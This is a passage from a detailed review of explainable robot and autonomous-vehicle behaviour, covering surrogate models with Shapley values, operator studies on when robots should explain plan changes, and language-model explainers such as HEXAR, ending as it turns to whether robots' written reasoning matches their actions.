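|---|---|---|
| Obstacle first | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
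| Progress first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The two values add up to 0.70, which is the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. In general, Shapley values add up to the difference between the starting prediction and the final one. With five features, there are 120 possible orders.

A classifier needs a value for every feature, so the usual way to leave one out is to fill in values from the recorded data and average the predictions. The starting figure of 0.2 is therefore the model's average prediction without any feature values from the moment being explained.

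In this example, an agent could reasonably name the obstacle as the main reason. But the calculation uses only the surrogate model, so 0.55 measures how much the obstacle contributed to the surrogate's output. The vehicle's own software might have used the obstacle differently or not at all.

The researchers could also find the reason for a prediction by following the decision tree's branches. They calculated Shapley values as a proof of concept, because more complex vehicles may one day need a surrogate model that nobody can read this way.

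### Why the river score was higher

Ten simulated missions, averaging 22.5 minutes each, produced 5,056 training instances. Each instance contained the five features and the vehicle's behaviour at one moment. The researchers collected another 1,331 instances on the river and tested the tree on them.

| | Simulation | River trial |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 5,056 | 1,331 |
| Behaviour missing from the data | None | Holding position |
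| Correct predictions | About 90% | 99% |
| Behaviours that the tree confused | Travelling, surveying, holding position and avoiding obstacles | Travelling and surveying |

The higher score does not mean that the model works better on real boats. SRPE points out that the river trial used only some of the objectives from the simulations. Holding position, which the tree had confused with other behaviours, did not occur in the trial. A fairer comparison would test the tree on simulated missions with the same objectives as the river trial.

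The number of instances also makes both tests look larger than they were. The simulations generated one instance every 2.7 seconds on average, and a vehicle may survey for several minutes, so one easy stretch can produce many correct predictions. Operators mainly need an explanation when the behaviour changes, but the researchers do not report the model's accuracy at those moments.

An overall score can also hide poor performance on rare behaviours. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes measuring the surrogate's accuracy separately for each class when some classes are much more common than others. The 2023 paper does report results for each behaviour. The tree's recall, the share of a behaviour's instances that it recognised, averaged 85%. This average seems to give every behaviour equal weight, and it is lower than the overall accuracy, so the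 tree probably did worse on the less common behaviours.

A more powerful model would not necessarily help. The neural network did no better than the tree, which suggests that the five features lack some of the necessary information. If the five values can be the same whether the vehicle is travelling or surveying, no model can tell the two apart from those values alone. The researchers reach a similar conclusion from the errors. In some cases the vehicle found an obstacle and started to replan, but then continued with its objective. The model missed this, probably because the data did not include the relevant part of the vehicle's internal state.

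The trial also didn't test the conditions that make underwater vehicles hard to follow. The 2022 plan included an underwater vehicle, but the published trial used only the two boats. A surface boat can send its data by radio, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how well the software would explain a vehicle whose reports arrive late or not at all.

### A false explanation

*A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* gives four explanations from a single mission. Three correctly describe Philos moving towards its launch point, avoiding an obstacle on the way to a survey, and later surveying an area. The other, for the third scenario, is wrong. Philos has already started its survey, but the "type of progress" feature has the value the model associates with travelling. The model therefore predicts travel, and the operator reads "USV Philos is moving towards the objective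 area to perform a survey."

This mistake is fairly harmless, since an operator would only think the survey was running late. But the sentence sounds as certain as the correct ones and fits the mission plan, and the software attaches no confidence label, so the operator has no reason to doubt it.

The Shapley values would not have helped a developer notice the error either, because they are identical, to every printed digit, to those for the correct explanation in the first scenario. In both cases the current objective has by far the largest value, while "type of progress", the feature the researchers blame for the error, has a value close to zero.

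These values may have a more basic problem. They should add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction for the behaviour in question, so the totals should normally differ between travelling, avoiding an obstacle and surveying. Yet the totals for the first three scenarios agree to seven decimal places (−0.3346297), and the fourth is almost the same (−0.3339). Most likely, all four sets of values refer to some other behaviour, which the model predicts about a third of the time on average but gave a probability near zero in each scenario. If so, the values explain why Philos was not performing that other behaviour.

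In the obstacle scenario, the generated sentence names the obstacle as the cause, even though the current objective has a Shapley value more than four times as large (−0.28, compared with −0.06 for the obstacle). The obstacle is surely the better answer for an operator, but the text generator evidently did not just select the feature with the largest value, and the researchers do not explain how it chose. If it always mentions an obstacle when the model predicts avoidance, the sentence depends on a template and the Shapley values add nothing to it.

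The agent could catch errors like the one in the third scenario simply by comparing the predicted behaviour with the vehicle's actual behaviour during a mission. The vehicle's software apparently makes the actual behaviour available, since the researchers recorded it to train the model. When the two differ, the agent could withhold the explanation and tell the operator "The vehicle is surveying. I can't explain why," which is less informative but true.

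### A correct prediction can have the wrong cause

The researchers conclude that their approach can discover the causes of autonomous decisions. But their tests measured only whether the model predicts the right behaviour, and a model can predict behaviour correctly while attributing it to the wrong cause.

Suppose obstacles appear in every training mission, but only on the way to the second survey area. A model could then predict avoidance from the current objective and be right every time, without using the obstacle feature. Its explanation would be that the vehicle changed course because it was heading for the second area. An operator who believed this would expect no obstacles on the way to the third area and would be surprised when the vehicle met one.

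In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) object that any surrogate model without causal assumptions may attribute a decision to a feature that merely correlates with the true cause. It may also answer "what if" questions about impossible situations. In the river model, for example, someone could change the current objective but leave "same objective" set to yes.

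There is some evidence that language models can give similar answers for different reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) examined whether researchers can learn about a closed model by studying an open one. They gave 11 models yes-or-no questions about short passages, removed one sentence of the prompt at a time, and measured how much each removal changed a model's leaning towards yes or no. When they compared the models in pairs, one model's leanings typically accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of removing sentences in one model accounted for only 45% of the variation in those effects in the other.

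Part of that gap came from easy agreement on the correct answer. It narrowed when Chlenski and colleagues compared only questions with the same correct answer, and it reversed when both models had answered correctly. These models also differ from the river surrogate in that neither was trained to imitate the other. The result is therefore a reason to test a surrogate's explanations separately, but it doesn't estimate how often they are wrong.

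The same kind of test would work for the boats and is easy to run in simulation. The researchers could replay a mission in which the vehicle avoided an obstacle, removing the obstacle and leaving everything else the same. If the vehicle keeps to its track, the obstacle caused the detour. They could repeat this for the other features and count how often a cause identified by the surrogate had changed the vehicle's behaviour.

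Even a surrogate that named the right causes would have limits. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained simple models to imitate neural networks and found that a close imitation could still miss what made the network more accurate than simpler models. A surrogate for a vehicle could similarly match its routine behaviour but miss the unusual decisions that prompt most questions. Imitation also can't show whether a decision was sensible. If the vehicle mistakes a patch of sunlight on the water for an obstacle and avoids it, a faithful surrogate will report that the vehicle detected an obstacle. The operator will need the camera image to see the mistake.

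### When the vehicle learns something new

The introduction to the 2023 paper says that results will show how the model performs after new behaviours are added, but the results section does not include any. This is an important omission, because easy updating was one of the main arguments for using a surrogate.

Without retraining, the model would have to classify any new behaviour as one of the six it was trained on. Suppose SeeByte adds a behaviour in which the vehicle abandons its survey and moves to shelter in bad weather. The model might classify this as travelling, and the operator might read that the vehicle is on its way to perform a survey. Comparing the prediction with the vehicle's reported behaviour would help here too, since the agent could detect that the reported behaviour's name was not in the model's training data.

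Retraining looks manageable, since the ten simulated missions total less than four hours and the tree trains in seconds. But to explain a new behaviour, developers would also have to make it occur often enough in simulation, write a sentence for it, and add a feature for whatever triggers it. In the bad-weather example, more data would not be enough, because none of the five features measures the weather. The method could reduce the work of keeping explanations up to date, but the researchers have not measured by how much.

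### Using the robot's own rules

Love and colleagues take the reasons from the software that controls the robot, which avoids the problem of imitation. Their method works for robots that use a behaviour tree, a branching program of conditions to check and actions to carry out. This tree runs the robot, unlike the decision tree in the river study. The method builds a causal model from the tree's structure and from designers' knowledge of which facts each part uses and changes.

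When someone asks why the robot did one thing and not another, the software searches the causal model for changes that would have led to the other choice. In one example, a robot ends a memory exercise after a wrong answer, and a caregiver asks why it did not repeat the sequence instead. The robot replies that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below. Because the software stores past states, it can also trace a decision back to an earlier event, which would suit an operator who regains contact and asks about a change of plan.

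In tests on simulated behaviour trees, the method gave correct explanations in real time, but it requires somebody to provide the tree and describe its parts. A manufacturer can do this for its own vehicles, whereas an organisation that runs vehicles from several companies may have only their data. A surrogate is more useful in that situation, provided someone has tested the causes it gives.

*Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments* (Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier system from the Heriot-Watt group that also used knowledge of the vehicle, combining sensor readings with a structured description of its hardware. The system could identify a fault, work out how it affected the plan, and report both in a sentence built from a template. The river model covers obstacles but has no feature for hardware faults, so the two approaches could complement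 each other.

### Tests with operators

The researchers did not formally test the 2023 system with operators. They mention an informal evaluation but do not give its results, and they leave a formal study for future work.

Gavriilidis's doctoral thesis, *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents* (2025), covers explanations that give a cause, answer "what if" questions, or contrast what happened with an alternative. It also compares sentences from templates with sentences from language models. Gavriilidis evaluated which styles users preferred and reports identifying those that most improved situation awareness. Preferences alone would be weak evidence of improved awareness, and freeze tests during missions with a change of plan would be stronger.

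The group planned to train a language model on its structured records. Such a model could answer a wider range of questions than fixed templates, but Love and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees that its explanations match the robot's reasoning. They also cite a user study in which people found a language model's explanations of a robot's behaviour tree less understandable and less trustworthy than those from templates.

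Researchers on autonomous ships face the same lack of evidence. *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* calls the usefulness of explanation techniques in real ship operations an open question. In that study, navigators try a mock-up of a more transparent system in a full-mission simulator. A similar set-up would suit the river software, because an experimenter could introduce an obstacle, show some operators a true explanation and others a false one, and record who interrupts the mission.

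## When a search-and-rescue robot should explain leaving its plan

The software on the Charles River boats could generate a sentence about every change of plan, but its developers did not test when operators would want an explanation. In *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021) compared a robot that explained its detours without being asked with one that explained them only when asked.

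### A collapsed building in Minecraft

The experiment took place in the video game Minecraft. A robot searched a partly collapsed building for victims while a participant followed it on live video. The participant had a paper floor plan from before the collapse, showing the robot's planned route, and marked every victim, blocked passage and new opening. The participant and the robot could also exchange text messages. A researcher was actually steering the robot and replying with scripted phrases.

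Sixty people, mostly university students, each did two 20-minute missions. Each mission contained four blockages and four unexpected openings that gave the robot a reason to leave its route. In the second mission, a wall also collapsed, and some victims would die unless the team reached them within ten minutes.

The researchers put 15 people in each of four groups:

- **Always explain:** the robot gave its reason for each detour unasked, and also answered questions.
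- **Explain if asked:** the robot gave reasons only when the participant requested them.
- **Trained to ask:** the robot behaved in the same way, but the participant had to open the practice session by asking it a question. In the other groups, the robot opened the session.
- **Never explain:** the robot answered requests for a reason with "sorry, I am unable to help you with that".

In every group, the robot also sent routine updates such as "205 is next". The researchers added the training after a pilot test in which most people did not ask the robot for information. They expected unprompted explanations to work best because people only have to notice and read them, whereas people who ask have to work out what they need to know, phrase and send a question, watch for the reply and read it.

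### More questions, but no better results

People who had practised asking requested the most information, and those who received explanations unasked requested the least. The extra questions were about things like the robot's location and progress, and the training did not lead to more "why" questions.

Chiou and colleagues measured team performance by the share of victims that the participant marked correctly. They measured shared situation awareness (what the person and the robot both know about the situation) by the share of blockages and openings marked correctly on the map. Neither measure differed significantly between the four groups, nor did trust or workload, although the training produced more communication than automatic explanation did.

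Chiou and colleagues conclude that explaining without being asked and answering further questions struck the best balance. They rely partly on one comparison, in which the "always explain" group drew more accurate maps than the group trained to ask (p = 0.020). But the overall test across the four groups found no significant difference (p = 0.136), and the researchers did not correct for the six possible pairwise comparisons. The "always explain" group also did not differ significantly from the group that never received an explanation.

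That is surprising, because a message that debris blocks a room contains what the participant had to put on the map. The researchers suggest that the video made many explanations unnecessary, since participants could often see the debris. The "always explain" group also had the least experience of Minecraft (3.3 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 5.7 in the "explain if asked" group), which may have hidden a benefit of the explanations. Explanations might make more difference to the operator of an underwater vehicle, who has no live video.

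### What did predict the results

In an analysis across all four groups, performance and awareness were best when the robot answered a moderate number of "why" questions, although such answers were rare compared with other messages. Teams also found more victims when participants volunteered information and when the robot asked questions, such as "Ready to move on to the next hallway?"

The results for the robot's unprompted messages were less consistent. Awareness was highest when the robot sent a moderate number of them, but the coefficients for performance have the opposite signs, so predicted performance falls and then rises as the number of messages increases. Together, the predictors accounted for about 21% of the variation in performance and 15% in awareness.

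These patterns do not show that a moderate number of explanations causes better results. The analysis treats 120 missions as separate cases, although they came from 60 teams. Teams performed better and sent more unprompted messages in their second mission, so practice could explain part of the link between messages and performance.

Another problem is that the researchers counted an explanation only if it followed a "why" question, and grouped the robot's unprompted explanations with routine updates. The "moderate" figure therefore leaves out most of what made the "always explain" robot different. The researcher playing the robot also sent more unprompted messages to the group trained to ask than to the "never explain" group, which the researchers acknowledge as a confounding factor.

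### Who has to notice the change?

An agent that explains only on request relies on the operator to notice a change. In one of the published chats, a participant saw on the video that the robot had skipped two rooms, asked "Why the deviation", and learned that the team had already searched them. Without the video, that participant would have had no reason to ask. The operator of an underwater vehicle may learn of a detour several minutes late, or never if the vehicle returns to its track between reports.

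Unprompted messages, like MIRIAM's alerts, avoid this problem, but the designer has to predict what will puzzle the operator. Chiou and colleagues assumed, without checking beforehand, that every departure from the plan needed an explanation. An operator who can clearly see a robot walking around a pile of debris probably doesn't need one.

In *Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust*, Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes propose that an alert should appear when new findings change a drone's recommendation, rather than whenever the findings change. They base this on an earlier experiment in which people wore a headset that projected a drone's findings onto the floor as a coloured map. Many said it was hard to notice changes outside their field of view. Participants did notice when the drone's recommended path suddenly switched direction, but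 most found this confusing.

For a remote vehicle, a reasonable compromise would be to send a short notice unprompted, such as "Route changed: obstacle ahead", and give more detail on request. The operator would then know there was something to ask about. None of the Minecraft groups tested this version, since the robot gave its reason either immediately or only when the participant asked.

### Goals the operator does not know

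In the Minecraft missions, the person and the robot had the same goal, and only the route changed. Chiou and colleagues suggest that explanations may matter more when a robot's goals could conflict with the operator's. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested such a case with 38 people who played a firefighting game alongside a robot. At one point the player asks for help and the robot declines to give it immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot gave a reason, but it recovered better over time when the robot gave one.

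An operator may also not know what the robot is trying to do. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022) presents a way to choose which planned actions a robot should mention so that a person can quickly work out its goal. Robots usually list their actions from first to last, but the first few are often the same whatever the goal.

The software estimates how likely the person thinks each of the robot's possible goals and plans is. For every combination of a given number of actions from the robot's real plan, it calculates how much mentioning those actions would raise the probability of the true goal and plan. The information gain is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The best actions to mention are those that appear in the robot's plan but not in the alternatives.

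As an invented example, suppose a search robot might be planning to search Room 205, inspect the east stairs or return to its charger. The operator considers these three goals equally likely and knows the plan for each:

- **Search Room 205:** go down the main corridor, enter the east wing, open the door of Room 205.
- **Inspect the east stairs:** go down the main corridor, enter the east wing, climb the stairs.
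- **Recharge:** go down the main corridor, return to the entrance, connect to the charger.

The robot's real goal is to search Room 205, and it can mention one action.

| Action mentioned | Goals still possible | Probability of the true goal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I will go down the main corridor." | All three | 1/3 | 0 bits |
| "I will enter the east wing." | Room 205, stairs | 1/2 | 0.58 bits |
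| "I will open the door of Room 205." | Room 205 | 1 | 1.58 bits |

The last action rules out two of the three goals, so the robot should mention it first, even though it will do it last.

Persiani and Hellström tested the method with ten people and a simulated warehouse robot, whose goal was to collect two coloured objects and leave by one of three doors. Participants saw a picture of the warehouse and read the robot's planned actions one at a time. After each one, they picked the robot's goal from three options or said they didn't know. The order of the actions varied between scenarios.

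When the robot mentioned the most informative actions first, participants' guesses were right 85% of the time after 20% of the plan, or about two actions. To do as well, they needed half the plan when the robot listed its actions in reverse, and almost all of it when it listed them from first to last. In one published example, the list in plan order starts with "I will navigate to the central corridor", while the informative list starts with "I will grab a red circle".

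The differences were statistically significant despite the small number of participants, but the task was easier than an operator's. Participants always chose from three goals, so random guessing would have been right a third of the time. An operator who asks what a robot is doing may have to think of the possible goals first.

The study also omits an obvious comparison with a robot that simply states its goal, such as "I am collecting a red circle and a blue cube, then leaving by the bottom door." The method may be more useful for deciding what to add to that statement, such as whether the robot will stop to recharge. An operator who wants to know what the robot will do next, perhaps to keep people out of its way, still needs the actions listed in order.

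### When a robot should justify new advice

In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023) estimate the path a person expects the robot to recommend, rather than the person's guesses about the robot's goal. In their game, drones with unreliable sensors search a maze for buried treasure and recommend a path to the player. A new sensor reading can make the drones recommend a different path, which may look like a mistake to a player who has not seen the reading.

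The software assumes that the player still expects the previous recommendation, and compares it with the new one in two ways:

- **Difference in reward:** how much the expected result of following the advice has changed.
- **Difference in path:** which squares are on one path but not on both, with nearby squares counting for more.

The software calculates the difference in path by raising a number below 1 to the power of each changed square's distance from the player and adding the results. With an invented value of 0.8, three changed squares at distances of 1, 2 and 3 add up to 1.95, while three at distances of 8, 9 and 10 add up to 0.41.

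The software weights each of the two differences, calculates a weighted sum of both, and uses the largest of these three values as the value of a justification. It shows the justification only if that value is greater than the penalty for interrupting the player. The designers have to set the weights and the penalty separately for each kind of task.

Ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction watched recordings of the game and rated how useful each justification would be, from 1 to 5. Justifications timed by the rule scored 4.16 on average, compared with 2.74 for those given every four turns and 2.34 for those given every turn. The rule and the four-turn schedule each produced five justifications, so the difference in their scores came from timing. But the rule's average covers only the moments it selected, so it could be high even if justifications would have been useful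 at other moments too.

In a larger online experiment, Luebbers and colleagues used this rule to time the justifications and varied what they contained. Some compared the expected results of the two paths, for example by giving the average number of moves each would take to reach a treasure. Others showed the chance of finding treasure at different places on the map, before and after the new readings. These are the averages for 91 players (80 for trust):

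| Measure | Expected results | Chances on the map | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the drones' advice | 83.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| The same, on turns when the rule called for a justification | 55.5% | 44.9% | 48.5% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Time per move | 1.35 s | 2.06 s | 1.90 s |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

Players who saw expected results followed significantly more of the advice and found significantly more treasure than either of the other groups. They also trusted the drones significantly less than players who saw the chances on the map, so trust ratings would have been a misleading guide to which of these two groups followed more advice. However, on the turns when a justification was due, players given either kind of justification did not follow significantly more advice than players given none.

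Following the drones' advice helped because the advice was good. Luebbers and colleagues warn that justifying advice by comparing expected results could make people rely too heavily on a bad system, because it gives them little to question. They recommend this kind of justification when the robot is better at the task than the person, and the map when the person is better. The experiment did not include drones that gave bad advice, so it could not test that recommendation. The reconnaissance experiments did include faulty robots.

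### A goal that nobody listed

Persiani and Hellström's method can only help a person choose between goals that are already in the software's estimate of what that person believes. Suppose the search robot detects a gas leak and gets a new goal of closing a valve in Room 205. If the robot says it will open the room's door, the operator will conclude that it is about to search the room. The software cannot fix this by choosing a better action to mention, because the new goal has a probability of zero in its estimate, and evidence about actions cannot raise a probability from zero.

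The researchers note that designers can build a larger model that includes the robot's possibilities and the person's. But someone still has to add the new goal to that model, and the operator has to learn that the goal exists.

The treasure game also has a fixed goal. New readings change where the drones expect to find treasure, but not the goal of finding it. If a drone had to leave the search to deal with a fire, the timing rule might trigger a justification because the recommended path had changed. The message would compare the two paths by how much treasure they would yield, without mentioning the fire. The Minecraft robot's prepared reasons for its detours also covered only blockages and openings.

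When a new goal arises, an operator would need a different kind of message that states the new goal, its cause and what will happen to the old goal. For example, the robot could say, "I have detected a gas leak. I am closing the valve in Room 205 and will then resume the search." The robot should send this message without being asked, because an operator who doesn't know about the new goal cannot ask about it.

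## HEXAR: language models answering questions from a home robot's records

A search robot's prepared sentences will not cover a goal that nobody listed in advance, such as closing a valve after a gas leak. A language model could still describe what happened, as long as the robot had recorded the leak and its decision to close the valve. The model could also accept the operator's question in almost any wording, whereas MIRIAM's parser failed on sensible questions that matched none of its patterns.

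The language model may invent a cause if the records leave out the real one. Developers can't check its answers before a mission the way they can check templates, so they have to control the model's input and test its answers.

### One model for all the records

Several earlier systems gave a single language model a log or summary of everything the robot had done. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) describes one that answers questions by feeding all the robot's logs to a model. The developers of that system tested it only on navigation.

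REFLECT summarizes events from the robot's plan, camera images and sound. It then checks whether each step of the plan succeeded. If a step failed, it prompts the language model to explain what went wrong in carrying out that step, and if every step succeeded, to explain what was wrong with the plan. RONAR writes summaries from the plan, camera images and the state of the robot's base and joints, and uses these summaries to explain failures.

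In all these systems, one model has to pick out the few relevant facts. HEXAR (Hierarchical Explainability Architecture for Robots) instead gives each part of the robot's software its own explainer, and a selector chooses which of them should answer.

### "Why did the robot not go to the kitchen?"

Love and colleagues use this question to show how people ask about a robot's behaviour without knowing which part of its software was responsible. They built HEXAR for a wheeled TIAGo robot that helps in a home. Suppose someone has asked it to fetch coffee from the kitchen, but the robot is still plugged into its charger, which disables autonomous navigation. HEXAR would handle the question like this:

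1. The selector retrieves the latest plan, which lists the skills the robot meant to use and how each one ended. It finds that navigation failed.
2. Because a skill failed, the selector chooses that skill's explainer. If the plan itself had been invalid, it would have chosen the planning explainer. Only when it finds neither problem does it ask a language model to pick the explainer that best fits the question.
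3. The selector passes on the question, the task, the list of skills and their outcomes, whether the plan was valid, and the time window of the task. The time window matters because the log may also contain failures from earlier tasks.
4. The navigation explainer takes the navigation log, removes repetitive and irrelevant lines, and gives the rest to a language model along with examples of problems that such logs can reveal.
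5. The model writes the answer. In a test with the charger, it wrote "I couldn't navigate because the robot is charging, which disables autonomous navigation."

Once a skill has failed, HEXAR selects an explainer without using the wording of the question. After a navigation failure, even a question about why the robot recommended a particular pizza would go to the navigation explainer. The evaluation could not expose this weakness because every test question was about the behaviour the researchers had set up.

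### Five explainers

The robot has four skills and a task planner, which turns a request into a sequence of skills.

| Part of the robot | How its explainer works | Why the technique suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the request, the plan, any errors and the status of each skill | Plans can go wrong in many ways that common sense can recognise |
| Navigation | A language model reads the filtered log | The navigation software already keeps a detailed log |
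| Asking a person for help | A causal model finds what would have led to a different outcome | The skill has several stages, and each can fail for its own reasons |
| Speech | A fixed sentence reports that the robot ran out of time | The explainer has only one failure to cover |
| Pizza recommender | A method called LIME ranks the ingredients by their influence on the recommendation | A trained classifier makes the recommendation from the list of ingredients |

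The explainer that covers asking a person for help gives the same kind of answer as the behaviour-tree method of Love, Andriella and Alenyà. For example, if the robot found someone who was too far away to ask, the causal model can calculate what distance would have been close enough. The causal model identifies the cause, and a language model then rewords the result. LIME serves a similar purpose to the Shapley values in the river study.

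Love and colleagues used five techniques partly to show that HEXAR can combine any explainers a developer chooses. The pizza recommender is a decision tree, so its developers could probably have read the reason for a recommendation directly from its branches.

### Results for 180 questions

The researchers devised 20 situations that might call for an explanation, such as an obstacle blocking a doorway or a person refusing to help. They created these situations by placing obstacles, changing the software's settings or inserting faulty plans. For each situation, they recorded the robot carrying out three versions of a task in a studio apartment, then asked three questions about each recording. Usually one question was general ("What happened?") and the others were more specific ("Why did it take you so long?"). This produced 180 recording-question pairs.

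The evaluation compared HEXAR with two alternatives. One gave a single language model all the same logs and settings. The other ran all five explainers every time and had a language model merge their answers, so comparing it with HEXAR isolates the effect of the selector. Every language model in the test was phi4, which has 14 billion parameters and can run on a consumer graphics card.

| Measure | HEXAR | One model with all the records | All five explainers, merged |
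|---|---|---|---|
| Named the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Named the cause and said nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Mean run time | 1.73 s | 7.86 s | 10.05 s |

The selector chose the right explainer 179 times out of 180. Its one mistake came when the planner had left out a trip to the living room and someone asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?" No skill had failed, so the language model picked the navigation explainer based on the question's wording. That explainer replied that it did not have enough information, which was unhelpful but did not mislead the person.

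Merging all five answers usually preserved the root cause but often added something false, most often from the planning explainer. In one test with the charger, the merged answer correctly blamed the charging but incorrectly added that the plan was also wrong because it skipped the kitchen. It seems that a language model asked to explain a sound plan will often report a fault in it, and that HEXAR avoids this mainly by not requesting that explanation.

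HEXAR's advantage over a single model came largely from one skill, asking a person for help, which accounts for eight of the 20 situations. HEXAR explains this skill with a causal model, and the single model did badly on it. The single model did fairly well where HEXAR's explainer was a language model or where the explanation was simple. These results support using a causal model for a complicated skill more strongly than they support dividing up the logs.

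A more capable language model might also narrow the gap, since phi4 is small by current standards. In *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (Duits, El Moutaouakil and Malavolta, 2026), nine commercial models correctly answered an average of 98.22% of questions about how the parts of a robot's software connect. But those models had a complete description of the connections, whereas a log may not contain the cause of a failure.

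The researchers knew all 20 causes in HEXAR's test in advance, and the navigation explainer's examples covered the problems that its log could show. The test therefore doesn't establish that HEXAR can explain an event nobody foresaw, and that ability is the main reason to prefer a language model to templates. The situations also usually had one main cause, and this version of HEXAR consults only one explainer. If a robot was late because it met an obstacle and then waited for help, explaining the delay would require two.

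Three of the researchers scored only the accuracy of the explanations, without knowing which system had produced them, and they rarely disagreed. Love and colleagues did not measure operators' situation awareness, and they leave user studies to future work. About 13 of the 180 explanations (7%) contained a false statement. User studies would need to include these explanations, because users may not notice the errors, as in the poster experiment.

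Full logs are too large to send from an underwater vehicle over a slow acoustic link, so HEXAR's explainers would probably have to run on the vehicle and send only their answers. The operator could not check those answers against the logs until the vehicle surfaced.

### Letting rules decide the facts

HEXAR's planning and navigation explainers use a language model to work out the cause. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) limit the model to rewording facts that the software has already established. The facts come from an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations with rules for drawing conclusions from them.

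In the test, a robot arm and a person inspected trays of 12 metal cases for computer drives. When the robot was unsure whether a case was damaged, it left the case for the person. For each of 18 runs with one person, the researchers recorded the number of inspections, the total time, and the "cost", which was the number of times the robot had been unsure.

The software then identified the typical runs. For each property, it found the shortest range of values that contained at least 68% of the runs (13 of the 18). A run was typical only if all three of its values fell within these ranges. The software also used rules to compare runs in pairs and determine, for example, that one was faster than another. An existing program turned these results into text.

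That text was accurate but almost unreadable, with sentences such as "'Plan X' has makespan 'Plan X makespan'". A language model, gpt-oss:20b, received it with instructions to make it shorter and simpler and keep the meaning. One result began "Plan X is cheaper, faster, shorter, and better than Plan Y." These are the averages for all 153 pairs at three levels of detail:

| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Readability before | Readability after | Word overlap (0–1) |
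|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 19 | 87.0 | 86.3 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 742 | 105 | 67.6 | 80.7 | 0.87 |
| High | 1,789 | 132 | 48.2 | 84.6 | 0.79 |

The readability score rises as words and sentences get shorter. When the researchers asked for an even shorter version, the model cut the two longer kinds of explanation to a little over 60 words. For one pair, it instead wrote 941 words that were harder to read than the original.

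Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues conclude that the rewriting preserved the meaning, but their test can't establish that because it counted how often each word appeared in the two texts and ignored the order. "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" contain the same words, so the test would count them as a perfect match. A program could check the meaning by extracting each comparison and number from the new text and looking it up in the ontology.

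The rewritten text is also less informative for an operator, although the ontology keeps it accurate. A cost of 3 means that the robot was unsure three times, but an operator reading the published explanation learns only that the plan "costs 3". The method compares only pairs of runs, so it cannot answer an open-ended question about why the robot was unsure, and the researchers did not test it with users.

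### What people want to ask

All the questions in HEXAR's test asked what had happened or why. In the dataset that Wachowiak and colleagues collected from people imagining a robot in their home, "why" questions made up only 9.8%. Another 6.1% concerned potential problems. These included 77 "what if" questions, about 4% of the total, such as "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?"

The dataset has no separate category for questions about how confident the robot was. They appear to belong to a leftover group of 14 questions, less than 1% of the dataset. This may be because most of the videos showed robots working smoothly, so viewers had little reason to wonder how sure the robot was.

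However, another 6.4% of the questions were about how the robot knew something, such as when food was ready to serve, and participants rated these among the more important ones. Participants also asked whether the robot had checked its work. A person who asks "How did you know?" may be trying to judge how much to believe the robot, and a confidence percentage would not answer that question.

People asked different questions depending on whether they had read a written report or watched a video. Details of how the robot did the task accounted for 36% of questions after a report but 16% after a video. Wachowiak and colleagues compare the report readers to a supervisor who returns after the robot has finished. The operator of an underwater vehicle, who sees brief messages and no video, is in a similar position and would probably ask for many such details.

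A language model can answer these questions only if the robot keeps the right records. A log of completed actions might show how long a task took. The robot also needs a list of its abilities, or a way to predict them, to say what it could do next. It would have to check the labels to say whether any food had expired, even if its task did not require checking them. A log alone cannot answer "what if" questions. HEXAR's causal model could answer some of them for one skill, but the researchers did not test this.

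### Robots that write out their own reasoning

HEXAR also depends on the robot's software having separate parts, each with its own records. Some newer robots instead use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, so they may have no navigation log or list of skills for an explainer to read.

Some of these models write out their reasoning before the robot moves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a pair of such models. If someone asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the planning model may check the weather forecast and issue the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The model that controls the robot breaks this into shorter steps, such as "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe", and sometimes into single motions, such as "move the gripper to the left". It adds this text to its input,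 then produces the movement.

Google DeepMind reports that the robot made more progress on long tasks when it wrote out its reasoning. Citing qualitative evidence, the company also says that people can read this text to inspect the robot's planned actions and predict its next steps, and that this increases trust and safety.

HEXAR writes its explanation after the robot acts, using records of what happened. Text that a model writes before moving the robot can influence the movement, so it is more likely to name the true cause. But the model also receives the camera images and the instruction, and the movement could depend on those instead of the text.

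### Does the text match the action?

An operator who relies on this text needs it to match the robot's actions and give the actual reasons for them. Researchers have tested for both since 2025.

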